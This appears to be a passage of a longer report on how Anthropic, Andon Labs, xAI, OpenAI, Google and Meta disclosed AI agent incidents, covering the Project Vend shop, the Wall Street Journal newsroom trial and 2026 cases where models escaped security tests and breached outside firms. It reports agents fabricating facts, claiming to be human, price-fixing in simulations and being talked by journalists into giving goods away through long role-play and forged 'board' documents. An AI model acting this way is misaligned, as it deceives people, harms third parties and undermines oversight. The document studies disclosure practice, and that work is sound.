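The cases are also anonymous, which adds to that problem. The business name in a case does not reliably identify its site. Claudius chose the name "Vendings and Stuff" for Anthropic's shop, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 used it to sign an email seeking to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the same name appears in a case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in which the agent invented a pricing team and then, when Petersson asked, names for its four members. Andon may have used the name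 at several sites or tried different developers' models at one, so the name is not enough to attribute a case to Anthropic's shop.

The structure of one site is a better clue to its identity. Andon describes a single deployment in which two agents ran daily operations under a CEO agent, and Anthropic described its own shop the same way in December. Andon has not confirmed that they are the same site, and even if they are, nothing connects it to the credit sale or the false inspection. If Andon confirmed the match, readers could compare two independent descriptions of the same CEO agent. Andon wrote that in months of work no operations agent had tried to overrule or sidestep the CEO's decisions. Anthropic's figures suggest that Claudius had little need to, since the CEO usually approved its requests.

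### Which omissions have a plain reason

Some omissions protect people, as when Anthropic replaced the names of a staff member and two suppliers with bracketed labels in its second report. This may not be enough to hide someone's identity from colleagues who saw the conversation. CONSORT's guidance says that full anonymisation can be difficult and that authors who withhold data should explain why.

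Length is another good reason to leave transcripts out of the text. Kapoor and colleagues note that the transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone would print or read. But Anthropic could have put a week of messages in a separate file, or published a random sample of fifty customer requests with their outcomes. A random sample would also have solved the problem of the anecdotes.

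Evaluators can have security reasons to leave out tricks that worked on the agent, and perhaps parts of the prompt that would help customers get around its instructions. But the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks evaluators to say explicitly what setting their results apply to, and publishing that information about a shop poses no danger.

None of these reasons prevents an outsider from checking the material in private. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the report. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators controlled access to anonymised transcripts, and recommends making this the default. It attributes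 the present lack of scrutiny to the resources that good log analysis requires and the weak consequences for skipping it. Both explanations are consistent with the shop experiment, since the shop made hardly any money and its customers enjoyed the stories.

Privacy and security don't explain many of the other gaps. Anthropic had to put the starting balance and the hourly fee in the prompt, but replaced both with placeholders for publication. Publishing them would not identify an employee or help a thief. The same is true of the dollar value of Cash's approvals, the number of discounts before Cash arrived, and the reason for choosing one story over another.

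These omissions may have innocent explanations. Anthropic may not want rivals to know what its models cost to run, but it could have estimated the bill at its public prices. The fee for Andon's services may be confidential, but Anthropic could describe the sponsor's role, which is mainly what medical journals ask about, without giving the amount. Perhaps nobody counted the interventions. If so, admitting it would have let readers know that "a great deal of human support" was an impression.

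A stronger defence of these omissions is that Anthropic presented Project Vend as a free-form experiment, not a formal study, and published an account that thousands of people could enjoy. That account is enough to support some of its claims. For example, one well-documented episode can show that an agent can come to believe it wears a blazer, and readers don't need to know the hourly fee or the starting capital.

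The defence fails for claims about money and progress. The June forecast about AI managers depends on costs that the reports leave out. In December Anthropic argued that new tools and procedures had made the shop more successful, and a reader judging that claim needs to know whether people were also helping more or less than before. If Andon's staff gave Claudius more reminders in the autumn, they were partly responsible for the better margins, and if they gave fewer, the improvement was greater than Anthropic claimed.

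The missing statement on funding and control would be the easiest omission to fix. CONSORT's guidance includes a model example from a trial funded by the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme, in which one sentence discloses that the funder had a role in the design, data, analysis and writing. Anthropic could be as brief in stating that it made the model, hosted the shop and wrote the report, and in saying whether it paid Andon and whether Andon read the draft and could have objected to it. This would not embarrass either company much, since everything except the payment and Andon's role in reviewing the draft is already apparent from the reports.

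Medical practice shows that a rule alone would not guarantee that reports describe the funder's role. According to the CONSORT guidance, 89% of 200 trials published in 2015 had a funding statement, but half did not report what the funder did. Journals can at least send a paper back if this information is missing, but Anthropic published on its own website, where no editor could ask for it.

The medical rules also raise a question about Anthropic's access to the evidence. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section saying that all authors should be able to review the data behind their results, and that agreements for sponsored research should expressly provide for this. The editors had in mind academics who depend on a company for their data. Although Anthropic reported on Project Vend itself, the shop's bank balance was an entry in the database of its contractor, Andon. Anthropic could read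 every message in its own Slack, but it has not said whether it checked the profits in its charts against Andon's records or took them as Andon supplied them.

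## Who decides when results appear

Anthropic published its reports on its own website, so it could choose when to release them. Its agent Claudius stopped claiming to be human on 1 April 2025, and Anthropic reported the episode on 27 June, 87 days later. Anthropic published its second report on 18 December, 174 days after the first. Anthropic gave no reason for either date.

### The office shop's calendar

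Anthropic published the results 71 days after the trial ended on 17 April, and some of that time went to reviewing the records and writing them up. Anthropic had no outsiders to warn, because the people the agent had alarmed worked for Anthropic or Andon Labs. It wasn't waiting for a fix either, since it did not know what had caused the episode. But the delay did make for a more favorable report, because by late June Anthropic could add that Andon had given Claudius better tools and made it more reliable. Anthropic had also already released a successor to the model that ran the shop. Whether either fact influenced the date is conjecture. A business that had the same model working on long tasks in April would have wanted to know about the episode sooner.

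The wait for the December report is harder to judge because Anthropic did not date the main episodes. Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, set out its revenue target for "Q3" in one message. If Cash meant the calendar quarter, it wrote that message by 30 September, at least 79 days before the public could read it. The false election came earlier, when staff were still choosing the CEO's name. The onion contract could have come any time after Cash took over, even a week before publication.

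Anthropic probably published on the same day as the Wall Street Journal, whose newsroom had hosted a machine. Anthropic's 18 December report refers readers to the newspaper's own account, so either the article was already online or Anthropic added the reference later. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, also dates the coverage to 18 December. This is weak support, because an AI system wrote the summary and it mentions newsrooms without naming the Journal. Two organisations rarely publish on the same subject on the same day by accident, and newspapers often accept an embargo in return for access, but neither party has described such an agreement.

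Anthropic promised in June 2025 to share updates. On 24 October 2026, 310 days after the December report, the page with that promise mentioned neither the second report nor a third, so the omission of a third proves little. Andon's founders have kept talking about the shop, and their remarks suggest that it was still running in mid-2026. The firm has also published its own finding about Claude Opus 5.

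If Anthropic has published nothing more, there are at least two plausible explanations. The shop may have become too ordinary to write about, which fits Petersson's remark that it was getting boring. Or it may have gone wrong after the agents began buying from Amazon themselves, a bigger step than any Anthropic described in December. The lack of further reports fits both explanations equally well and shows only that Anthropic had no public obligation to report by a certain date.

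### Four developers and one testing firm

Delays in reporting matter more when an agent has affected people outside the experiment. In the summer of 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests run with Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023. Everyone involved had meant the tests to be simulations with no internet access, but they accidentally became something like field experiments on companies that had not agreed to take part.

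On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July, then published the report on 30 July.

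The earliest of these incidents happened in April, at least 91 days before the announcement. Anthropic knew about all three for only six of those days. For the rest of the time, the evidence sat unread in its transcripts, which it conceded that both it and Irregular could have reviewed more thoroughly. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so if Anthropic had not looked for the incidents, they might never have been announced.

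*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on Tuesday 4 August OpenAI disclosed its own incident involving Irregular. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) cites an unnamed person who said the incident arose in the same Irregular evaluation as Anthropic's. Neither article reports when the incident happened or why OpenAI disclosed it that day. The most likely reason is Anthropic's post five days earlier, but that is a guess from the order of events.

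Meta followed with a statement on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, notes that the news site The Information had reported the incident earlier that day. Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. The press report probably determined when Meta made its statement, which came hours later, before the company had finished its investigation.

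Google waited until Friday 18 September to confirm three cases from May. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified all "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic had told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, so the warning to Google and Meta may well have resulted from Anthropic's review, though Irregular has not said so. Meta went public within about two weeks of the warning, and Google did so after about seven.

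According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google did not disclose the incidents until the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google argued that they did not need to be made public because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. Jack Cable, head of the AI security start-up Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

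The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google opened an investigation in July and informed the three businesses. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified the authorities. Google says that its model stopped by itself each time. Its position was therefore that it needed to tell the victims but not the public. That position is defensible for a single harmless incident, but silence would have left outsiders unaware that a fourth developer had had the same problem.

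Irregular knew about all these cases but was not the first to announce any of them. It confirmed its part when reporters called, and in August its chief executive, Dan Lahav, published an 11,000-word essay on AI security that left out the specifics. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Lahav told a London conference, after all four developers had made their disclosures, that human error and time pressure were to blame. It adds that he had still disclosed few technical details. Anthropic had called the cause a "misunderstanding" in its July post, and Meta had blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in August.

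### What sets the date

An investigation can take a long time for good reasons. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the last events it covered, and METR documented much of what it did in that time, including visiting OpenAI and exchanging drafts. OpenAI had already told the public the basic facts five weeks before the report. Google was also investigating, but it made a public statement only after the Journal asked questions.

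Affected parties should usually hear before the public does. Security researchers do this with software flaws, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers how the company reports flaws in other people's programs to the maintainers. Anthropic allowed three days between its notices and its announcement. It had still not reached the third organisation when it published, and it named none of them. It promised one lightly redacted transcript within a week and held back the others to protect the organisations.

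Waiting for a security fix is a weaker explanation here. Irregular said on 5 August that it had no open issues, and Lahav later claimed that the firm had solved the problem on the day it arose. If so, Google was not still waiting for that fix in September. It might have wanted to give the three businesses time to secure their own systems, but it gave a different reason.

A product launch often sets the publication date of outside test results that appear in a system card. Whether a launch affected the timing of the Irregular disclosures is conjecture. Griffin and Metz write that Meta had recently released its model, Muse Spark 1.1, when it acknowledged the incident, but they do not report whether Meta knew of the incident before the release.

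| Case | When it happened | When it became public | What is documented about the date | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius claims to be human | 31 March–1 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | The trial ran until 17 April | Anthropic waited until it could report better tools |
| Project Vend, second phase | Mostly undated | 18 December 2025 | Anthropic pointed readers to the Journal's article | The two agreed on a date |
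| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July; METR's report on 26 August | METR's visits and the exchange of drafts | How much sooner METR could have finished |
| Anthropic and Irregular | From April 2026 | 30 July | OpenAI's news prompted the search; notices went out on 27 July | Whether Anthropic would have searched without that news |
| OpenAI and Irregular | Not reported | 4 August | Nothing | Anthropic's post prompted it |
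| Meta and Irregular | Not reported | 5 August | The Information reported it first | Meta would have waited for its full retrospective |
| Google and Irregular | May 2026 | 18 September | The Journal asked; Google had judged disclosure unnecessary | Google would never have disclosed it |

### A deadline in practice

On 16 September, two days before Google's admission, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing suspected cases of misalignment (a model acting against its makers' or users' intentions). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee may flag a case. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, will take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for them. OpenAI may issue an early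 notice while it investigates, but security or legal duties can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a disclosure decision can appeal to senior leadership.

According to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it harmed no one. Google's reason for not disclosing would not have been enough under these rules.

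OpenAI published six older cases on the same day, so its earlier delays can be measured. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered them. OpenAI published one case 38 days after discovering it on 9 August, one 69 days after discovering it on 9 July, and at least two 114 days after discovering them on 25 May. The delays were partly due to OpenAI saving up cases to publish together. If the new deadline had been counted from the day of discovery, the August case would have been due by the 25th even with a minor investigation.

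The reported rules do not make clear when the deadlines start to run. If they start only after OpenAI assigns a case to a track, the company could take weeks to choose the track and still meet every deadline. The rules are also loosest for cases like those at Irregular, because a model that enters a stranger's system involves a third party. A developer in Google's position could have adopted all of OpenAI's rules and still had no fixed date for telling the public.

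How a company classifies an incident can also delay its disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks about a separate incident involving a wiki and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had treated the breach as a security incident, with an established response, and the wiki incident more like a research finding. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

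OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Once a company becomes aware of an incident, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report some other serious incidents. These reports go to regulators, so a company could meet the deadlines without telling the public anything. The code also covers only serious incidents, and most of what OpenAI published in September was not serious.

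### For and against a fixed date

The events of July are the best argument for publishing quickly. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. If OpenAI had waited until METR finished on 26 August, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open internet connection for another five weeks. A private warning could also have worked, and Meta seems to have found out through one from Irregular. But private warnings reach only the people the sender thinks to contact, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to suspect a similar fault in Anthropic's tests with another firm.

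A fixed date would also help evaluators. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said that the firm had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. The firm depends on those relationships and would have put them at risk by announcing a customer's breach unprompted. If the contract named a date, the evaluator could publish on that day without appearing disloyal to its customer.

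However, quick reports contain more mistakes. On a short deadline, METR might have published its misreading of an agent's name. Anthropic had to correct its quick post, though only the name of an evaluation. Quick reports can also contain too little information. METR had trouble grading the severity of many agent incidents because the public accounts gave so little detail.

OpenAI's option of an early notice addresses much of this objection. Anthropic had already taken this approach, announcing the facts on 30 July and leaving the deeper analysis for later, including a METR review that it was still planning at the end of August. The promised analysis may never come, however, so the later report also needs a date.

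A more serious problem is that a reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident favours companies that don't look. Anthropic read through its records and had three embarrassing incidents to announce within a week. A developer that left its transcripts unread would have had nothing to report and would have broken no rule. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had all reported incidents months after they happened, but in Anthropic's case nearly all of that time passed before it knew. A duty to review the logs of risky tests within, say, two weeks would have shortened that delay, whereas a publication deadline would not.

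Rules written for breaches are also poorly suited to an office shop. Claudius did something odd most weeks, and six-day notices about discounts and emoji would make the few episodes that mattered harder to notice. They could also spoil the experiment, because customers who read about a trick would try it. A regular reporting schedule would work better. Anthropic could have said in June 2025 that it would publish the shop's figures every six months, good or bad, with an earlier notice if the agent harmed anyone outside the company. Readers in October 2026 would then have known whether a report was overdue.

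## Vending machines at xAI, OpenAI and other companies

Anthropic published two reports, though they left much out. xAI and OpenAI have also had Andon Labs vending machines in their offices, but neither appears to have published anything comparable. Most of what the public knows about these machines comes from remarks by Andon's founders.

### The known sites

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Petersson said that Andon installed a machine in xAI's office "two weeks after or something like that". The Cognitive Revolution released the interview on 16 August, so the machine opened between mid-July and then. Its name, the Grokbox, appeared in a photo that somebody had posted, and Backlund gave the name in the interview because he thought the photo had already made it public. The founders talked about the machine as running on Grok but did not say which version. They mentioned that xAI's staff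 chatted with it and tried to jailbreak it, but not what it sold.

Even less is known about OpenAI's machine. *What happens when AI runs a store*, a spring 2026 issue of Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, mentions in one sentence that Andon has machines in OpenAI's and xAI's offices. Heath had just interviewed Petersson for a podcast, so Petersson is the likely source.

At about the same time, Petersson told Latent Space that most AI laboratories now had a vending machine "running a Claudius instance". He more likely meant the agent software that Andon built for Claudius than Anthropic's Claude model itself, since Backlund had said that Andon ran different models at different sites.

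Y Combinator also hosted a machine. Backlund said "we had that one for a while", which suggests that it is no longer there. Fortune's video *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona*, from one of the magazine's conferences, covers a machine that used Andon's technology and Claude. This machine was probably part of the trial with Fortune's journalists in mid-2026.

| Host | Start | Model | Tasks described | Last known status | Source |
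|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Mid-July to mid-August 2025 | Grok, version not given | Chatting with staff | Running in spring 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution; Sources |
| OpenAI | By spring 2026 | Not given | None | Running in spring 2026 | Sources |
| Y Combinator | Not given | Not given | None | Probably closed by spring 2026 | Latent Space |
| Fortune | Probably mid-2026 | Claude | Running a vending machine for a conference trip | Temporary | Fortune |

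Andon counted seven machines in August 2025. Anthropic reported four in December, so even if it already had all four in August, and xAI had one, two more were in offices that Andon has not named.

### Incidents without a location

In these interviews, the founders tell many stories about their agents but place none of the incidents at xAI or OpenAI. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked how xAI's machine compared with Anthropic's. Backlund replied that they "can't really say too much" about the differences, but his general impression was that Grok was very efficient, Claude was a bit more emotional, and both behaved much as they had in the simulation. Petersson added that Grok talked more like a salesman and was harder to jailbreak. When Labenz asked whether they had a number to support that, Petersson said it was only an observation.

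Some of their stories could have happened at almost any site. In one, an agent tried to buy five items at about $500 each, but the purchase failed because it had only about $1,600. It then bought three, which left roughly $100 to run the business. Labenz asked whether all models spent money like this, and Petersson said Andon had not tried every model in a real shop.

Another agent claimed to have met a friend at an international snack conference a year earlier. When staff asked it to invite the friend to speak at their office, it backed out, saying that the two had only chatted briefly and that it would not feel comfortable asking. Backlund called this agent Claude, so it was not the Grokbox and may well have been Anthropic's shop. Andon Labs also reported that an agent at an unnamed site set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

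Listeners could easily attribute these stories to the wrong company. Labenz opened the episode with an introduction written by Claude. It mentions the machines at Anthropic and xAI together, then describes "the stories from these deployments". Where the founders identify a site for these stories, it is Anthropic's shop. Someone who heard only the introduction might believe that Grok had also claimed to be human.

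### Petersson at the Grok 4 launch

Petersson appeared in xAI's launch broadcast because Grok 4 had come top in Andon's simulated vending test. The appearance may be the most widely seen link between Andon and xAI, but it provided no information about the Grokbox, which did not yet exist. He told Labenz that Andon had run the test as usual and that the appearance was "great for us as a company".

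Labenz asked how Andon balanced honest disclosure against keeping its customers happy. Petersson said he didn't know whether xAI would have invited him if Grok had come fourth, but thought probably not, and he conceded that the effect of this on the founders' subconscious was perhaps concerning. If developers put an evaluator on stage only after a good score, the public will mostly see the evaluator praising models, which can mislead viewers even if nobody alters a result.

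Petersson hoped that Vending-Bench would become so standard that a developer would draw attention by leaving out its score. That could work for a simulation, because Andon can run any model it has access to and publish a ranking, but not for a machine in a private office, where outsiders may not know there is anything to report.

Labenz's more serious objection was that Grok had been calling itself Hitler online in the run-up to the launch and xAI did not mention this in the broadcast. He asked whether Andon, as a safety company, had given xAI cover. Petersson said he would understand the criticism if Andon had presented Vending-Bench as proof that a model was ready for release, which it had not. His answer addresses what Andon intended, but a viewer who knew only that a safety company had tested Grok 4 could still have been reassured.

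### Comparing models when only one developer reports

Claude's claim to be wearing a blazer, its discounts and its onion contract are all publicly documented, but there is no similar public record of Grok at xAI or of any model at OpenAI. This difference doesn't show that Claude was the worst shopkeeper, because it could come from what each company published. If each company's agent made thirty serious mistakes in a year, and one company published ten of them while the others published none, the record would look just as lopsided.

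Even if everything were published, the deployments would not be fully comparable, because the customers differ, partly in response to the model itself. Petersson suggested that customers may take on the machine's personality, reversing the saying that a dog takes on its owner's. Grok was hard to jailbreak, so xAI's staff may have turned to more sophisticated tricks. Claude was emotional, so Anthropic's staff treated it more like a pet.

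How often an agent is fooled depends heavily on the kind of trick. Backlund said that Claude usually resisted attempts of one or two messages but always believed a story built up over ten messages or more. In a hypothetical comparison, customers try 100 short tricks on one agent, and 10 succeed. Customers of a second agent find that short tricks seldom work, so they try 50 short ones, of which 2 succeed, and 50 long ones, of which 15 succeed. The second agent has been fooled 17 times and the first only 10, but short tricks worked on the second agent 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the first, and nobody has tested the first agent on long ones.

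The scaffolds may also differ, but the founders have not described the ones at xAI or OpenAI. Andon added a memory of each customer after the machines had become a source of office jokes, and Anthropic's shop later gained a CEO agent. An agent's name might have some effect too. Labenz suggested, half seriously, that an agent with a less pretentious name than Claudius might not have minded Backlund's curt replies.

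The Grokbox had been open for a month at most when the founders' comparison came out, while Claudius had started five months earlier. Claudius claimed to be human less than three weeks into its trial, so a month is long enough for something strange to happen, but a quiet first month at xAI would have been weak evidence that Grok was more stable. The founders had also already seen Grok and Claude behave differently in the simulation, which may have affected what they noticed in the offices.

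Andon also can't read every model's reasoning equally well. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon can't really read Grok's reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether Grok plans to lie. Andon has found such plans in Claude's reasoning. Evaluators therefore have more chances to find dishonesty when a developer lets them read more of its model's reasoning.

Andon can remove many of these differences in simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same simulated street. Petersson has said that recent Claude models lie and fix prices in such tests far more often than OpenAI's models do, although he acknowledged that OpenAI's might just be better at hiding it. These tests suggest that the impression that Claude behaves worse may be partly right,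 but the fact that Anthropic wrote about its shop while other companies did not is no evidence for it.

A real shop could offer a similar comparison if its owner changed only the model. When a Latent Space host proposed trying several models in one shop, Petersson said Andon was definitely planning to. That would be easier in a store that Andon owns than at OpenAI, which might not welcome a rival's model.

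### Why xAI and OpenAI may not have reported

Confidentiality is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but that evidence mainly concerns Andon's silence. Backlund's "can't" suggests a restriction, though he did not say who had imposed it. The founders were just as guarded about Mythos, an Anthropic model they had tested before its release, and said only what Anthropic had already published in its system card. Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for the developers' silence, because xAI and OpenAI would not need Andon's permission to describe their own offices unless a contract required it.

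Andon may have left Grok out of its safety report because it had promised anonymity. The report's examples involve only Anthropic and OpenAI models, which Andon could have used at several companies. An example from a Grok model would have pointed to xAI, the only host known to use Grok. This is an inference, and xAI's machine may instead have been too new to supply a good example.

Reputation is a plausible motive for the developers, but the evidence is indirect. xAI invited Petersson to its launch after Grok 4 ranked first. According to Sources, OpenAI's Sam Altman shared Andon's results for GPT-5.5 to mock Anthropic, whose models had behaved worse. Both companies were evidently willing to publicise Andon's work when it flattered them. There is no public evidence that either has had an embarrassing shop to hide.

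The machines may have produced little worth reporting, since Petersson said the chats at xAI and Anthropic were pretty similar, with staff at both trying to jailbreak the agent. But Backlund found both sites interesting "in different ways" and thought Andon learned somewhat different things from each. xAI could at least have reported how often its staff's jailbreak attempts worked.

There is no evidence that xAI or OpenAI lacked the staff to write a report, but Petersson told Latent Space that laboratories move slowly and that bureaucracy made it impossible to add something as simple as a camera to a machine. A public report with the company's name on it would probably be harder. Andon itself always has too much to do, and one of its employees likes to joke, "We need more projects."

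The companies may also never have thought of the machines as research. Petersson thought xAI did not even connect Vending-Bench with safety, and he said the machine had become perhaps the biggest source of internal jokes at every company that had one. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team treated its machine as an experiment and wrote up the results, whereas a company that saw its machine as a mascot would have little reason to report on it. This explanation fits the known facts at xAI without assuming that anyone wanted to hide anything, though it rests on the supplier's impressions. Nobody has offered a similar account for OpenAI.

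Andon could fill some of the gap, because it has records from all its sites. In *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report* (2025), a LessWrong post, the firm said it intended to share alarming incidents from its machines periodically. Incidents alone would not allow a fair comparison, but Andon could also publish the same few figures for every site, such as weekly sales, the number of interventions, and how many attempts to trick the agent succeeded. It would need xAI's consent to include the Grokbox, because readers could identify the company from the shop's use of Grok even if Andon left out its name.

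## The Wall Street Journal trial, reported by its host

The Wall Street Journal hosted a vending machine run by an AI agent in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025 and, unlike xAI and OpenAI, published an account of it. Stern (2025), the paper's technology columnist, reported in the headline of *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* that the shop had lost "hundreds of dollars", and below it that the agent had given away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. Other outlets retold the story in detail, and some put the loss higher.

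### The newsroom shop

The idea for the trial seems to have come from Anthropic. Its staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so, in Anthropic's words, "we brought in reinforcements". WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), a radio interview with Stern, describes the machine as a loan from Anthropic.

According to Lidovky.cz's *Velký Jazykový model dostal na starosti svačinový automat*, a Czech newspaper column about the trial, Anthropic chose snacks because selling them seemed the simplest business. Claudius ran on a touch-screen terminal beside a fridge but was not connected to it, so the agent could track its stock only by ticking items off a list. Stern filled the fridge on its instructions, a job that Andon's staff did at Anthropic. She was also a customer, and when she suggested Chomps, a brand of meat stick, Claudius agreed and the sticks arrived.

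Wilkins gives the fullest second-hand account of the trial's terms in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Like Globes' version of the Journal's article, it reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed a person's approval for every purchase, but could later spend up to $80 per order on its own.

Wilkins calls the model Anthropic's most advanced, but that probably wasn't true for the whole trial. Anthropic wrote that the reporters tested the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend, the first with a single agent and the second with newer models and Seymour Cash as CEO. If each set-up came with its original models, the newsroom began with one that Anthropic had replaced in its own shop months earlier. Wilkins does not mention a switch and introduces Claudius and Cash together, but Cash does nothing until late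 in the story, which fits a CEO who arrived partway through the trial.

### How everything became free, twice

Claudius was strict at first. It told one journalist, "I will not be ordering PlayStation 5s under any conditions." About 70 journalists then gained access to its Slack channel.

One of them, the investigative reporter Katherine Long, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius. Lidovky.cz reports that she tried to convince it that it was a vending machine at Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour event on a Monday when everything would be free, and presented it as an economic experiment.

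Long's success fits Backlund's remark that Claude falls for long stories more readily than for short tricks. A comparison Lewis-Kraus made in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (February 2026) may help explain it. He likened models to actors, who take on an assigned role and pick up small cues about how to play it. Anthropic had given Claudius the role of shopkeeper, and Long spent 140 messages offering it a different one. Lewis-Kraus was discussing Anthropic's own shop, so applying his idea to the newsroom is an inference.

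Another journalist used a simpler trick, telling Claudius that charging for goods broke the Journal's policy, and prices dropped to zero again. An agent has good reason to obey its host's rules, but Claudius seems to have had no way to check them. Other staff persuaded it to sell more than snacks, and it ordered wine, a PlayStation 5 and a live betta fish.

Cash then announced that it had stopped the free promotion. It did better here than in Anthropic's own offices, where Anthropic reported that it approved most requests for leniency. Long came back with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Cash argued at first, then gave in, and everything was free again.

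If Cash did arrive with the second set-up, both set-ups ended with free goods, but they may not have been equally easy to fool, because the journalists had practised on the first by the time the second was running. The wider Slack access and the $80 allowance also came in during those three weeks, and Wilkins dates none of the changes. At least three changes could explain why Claudius went from refusing a PlayStation to buying one: more customers, more freedom to spend, and a different set-up.

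### How much the shop lost

According to Stern's headline, the shop lost hundreds of dollars. In *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, a post on the blog Boing Boing, Toohey (2025) wrote that it finished more than $1,000 in the red. Wilkins wrote that it was about $1,000 in debt, and the OECD's incident database records losses of over $1,000.

These could be three different results. A shop that starts with $1,000 and loses hundreds still has money left. If it loses just over $1,000, it is slightly overdrawn. If it ends $1,000 in debt, it has lost $2,000. The writers may all have been paraphrasing one figure from the Journal, in which case the looser phrases ("in the red", "in debt") probably overstate the loss. At Anthropic's office, a balance below zero was supposed to mean bankruptcy, so a shop under the same rule should not have been able to end up $1,000 in debt.

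The PlayStation makes the figure even harder to interpret. The console costs roughly $500 in American shops, about half the starting balance and more than six times what Claudius could spend on one order without approval. Either a person approved the purchase or the limit did not work as described. Wilkins doesn't mention who approved it. At other sites, Andon's staff always had a say in large purchases. If somebody at Andon, Anthropic or the Journal let the order through to see what would happen, that person is responsible for much of the loss. Had they refused, Claudius would still have been fooled but would have lost much less money.

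### Anthropic's account beside the Journal's

Anthropic's December report described the onions, the security job and the false election at length. It then covered the newsroom trial in four sentences and referred readers to the Journal for the rest.

| | The Journal's story, as others retold it | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the trial | A test devised by Anthropic's red team | Its own staff were growing tired of testing Claudius |
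| Length | Three weeks | Not given |
| Testers | About 70 journalists | The Journal's reporters, no number |
| Set-up | Claudius and Cash | The set-ups from phase one and phase two |
| Money | $1,000 to start; losses of hundreds of dollars or over $1,000 | No figures |
| Episodes | Free promotion, PlayStation, wine, live fish, forged documents | "Creative ways" to get free stuff |
| End | The team in charge stopped it | Not mentioned |

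Anthropic could reasonably leave the newspaper's story for the newspaper to tell, particularly if the two had agreed on a publication date, and it did send its readers to an account that was critical of its product. The missing figures matter more because Anthropic's main evidence that the shop had improved is a combined profit chart in the same report, and Anthropic did not say whether that chart includes the newsroom. If it doesn't, it leaves out the customers who did the shop the most damage.

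Andon Labs does not appear to have published an account of the trial, though it probably has the best evidence, because its software would have recorded each order and who approved it. Petersson's later boast, which Lichtenberg reported, is about how well the office shop was doing by autumn 2025. By mid-December, journalists had talked the same kind of shop into giving everything away.

Participants and commentators also disagreed about how to judge the result. Wilkins thought it was an unmitigated disaster. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, called it "enormous progress" and said he would expect Claudius or a similar model to make a lot of money one day. The trial alone doesn't support his view, because it ended with free goods. He may have been comparing Claudius with the shop of the previous spring, and the better margins at Anthropic's offices do support that comparison.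 WBUR advised its listeners not to rush to hire an AI bot.

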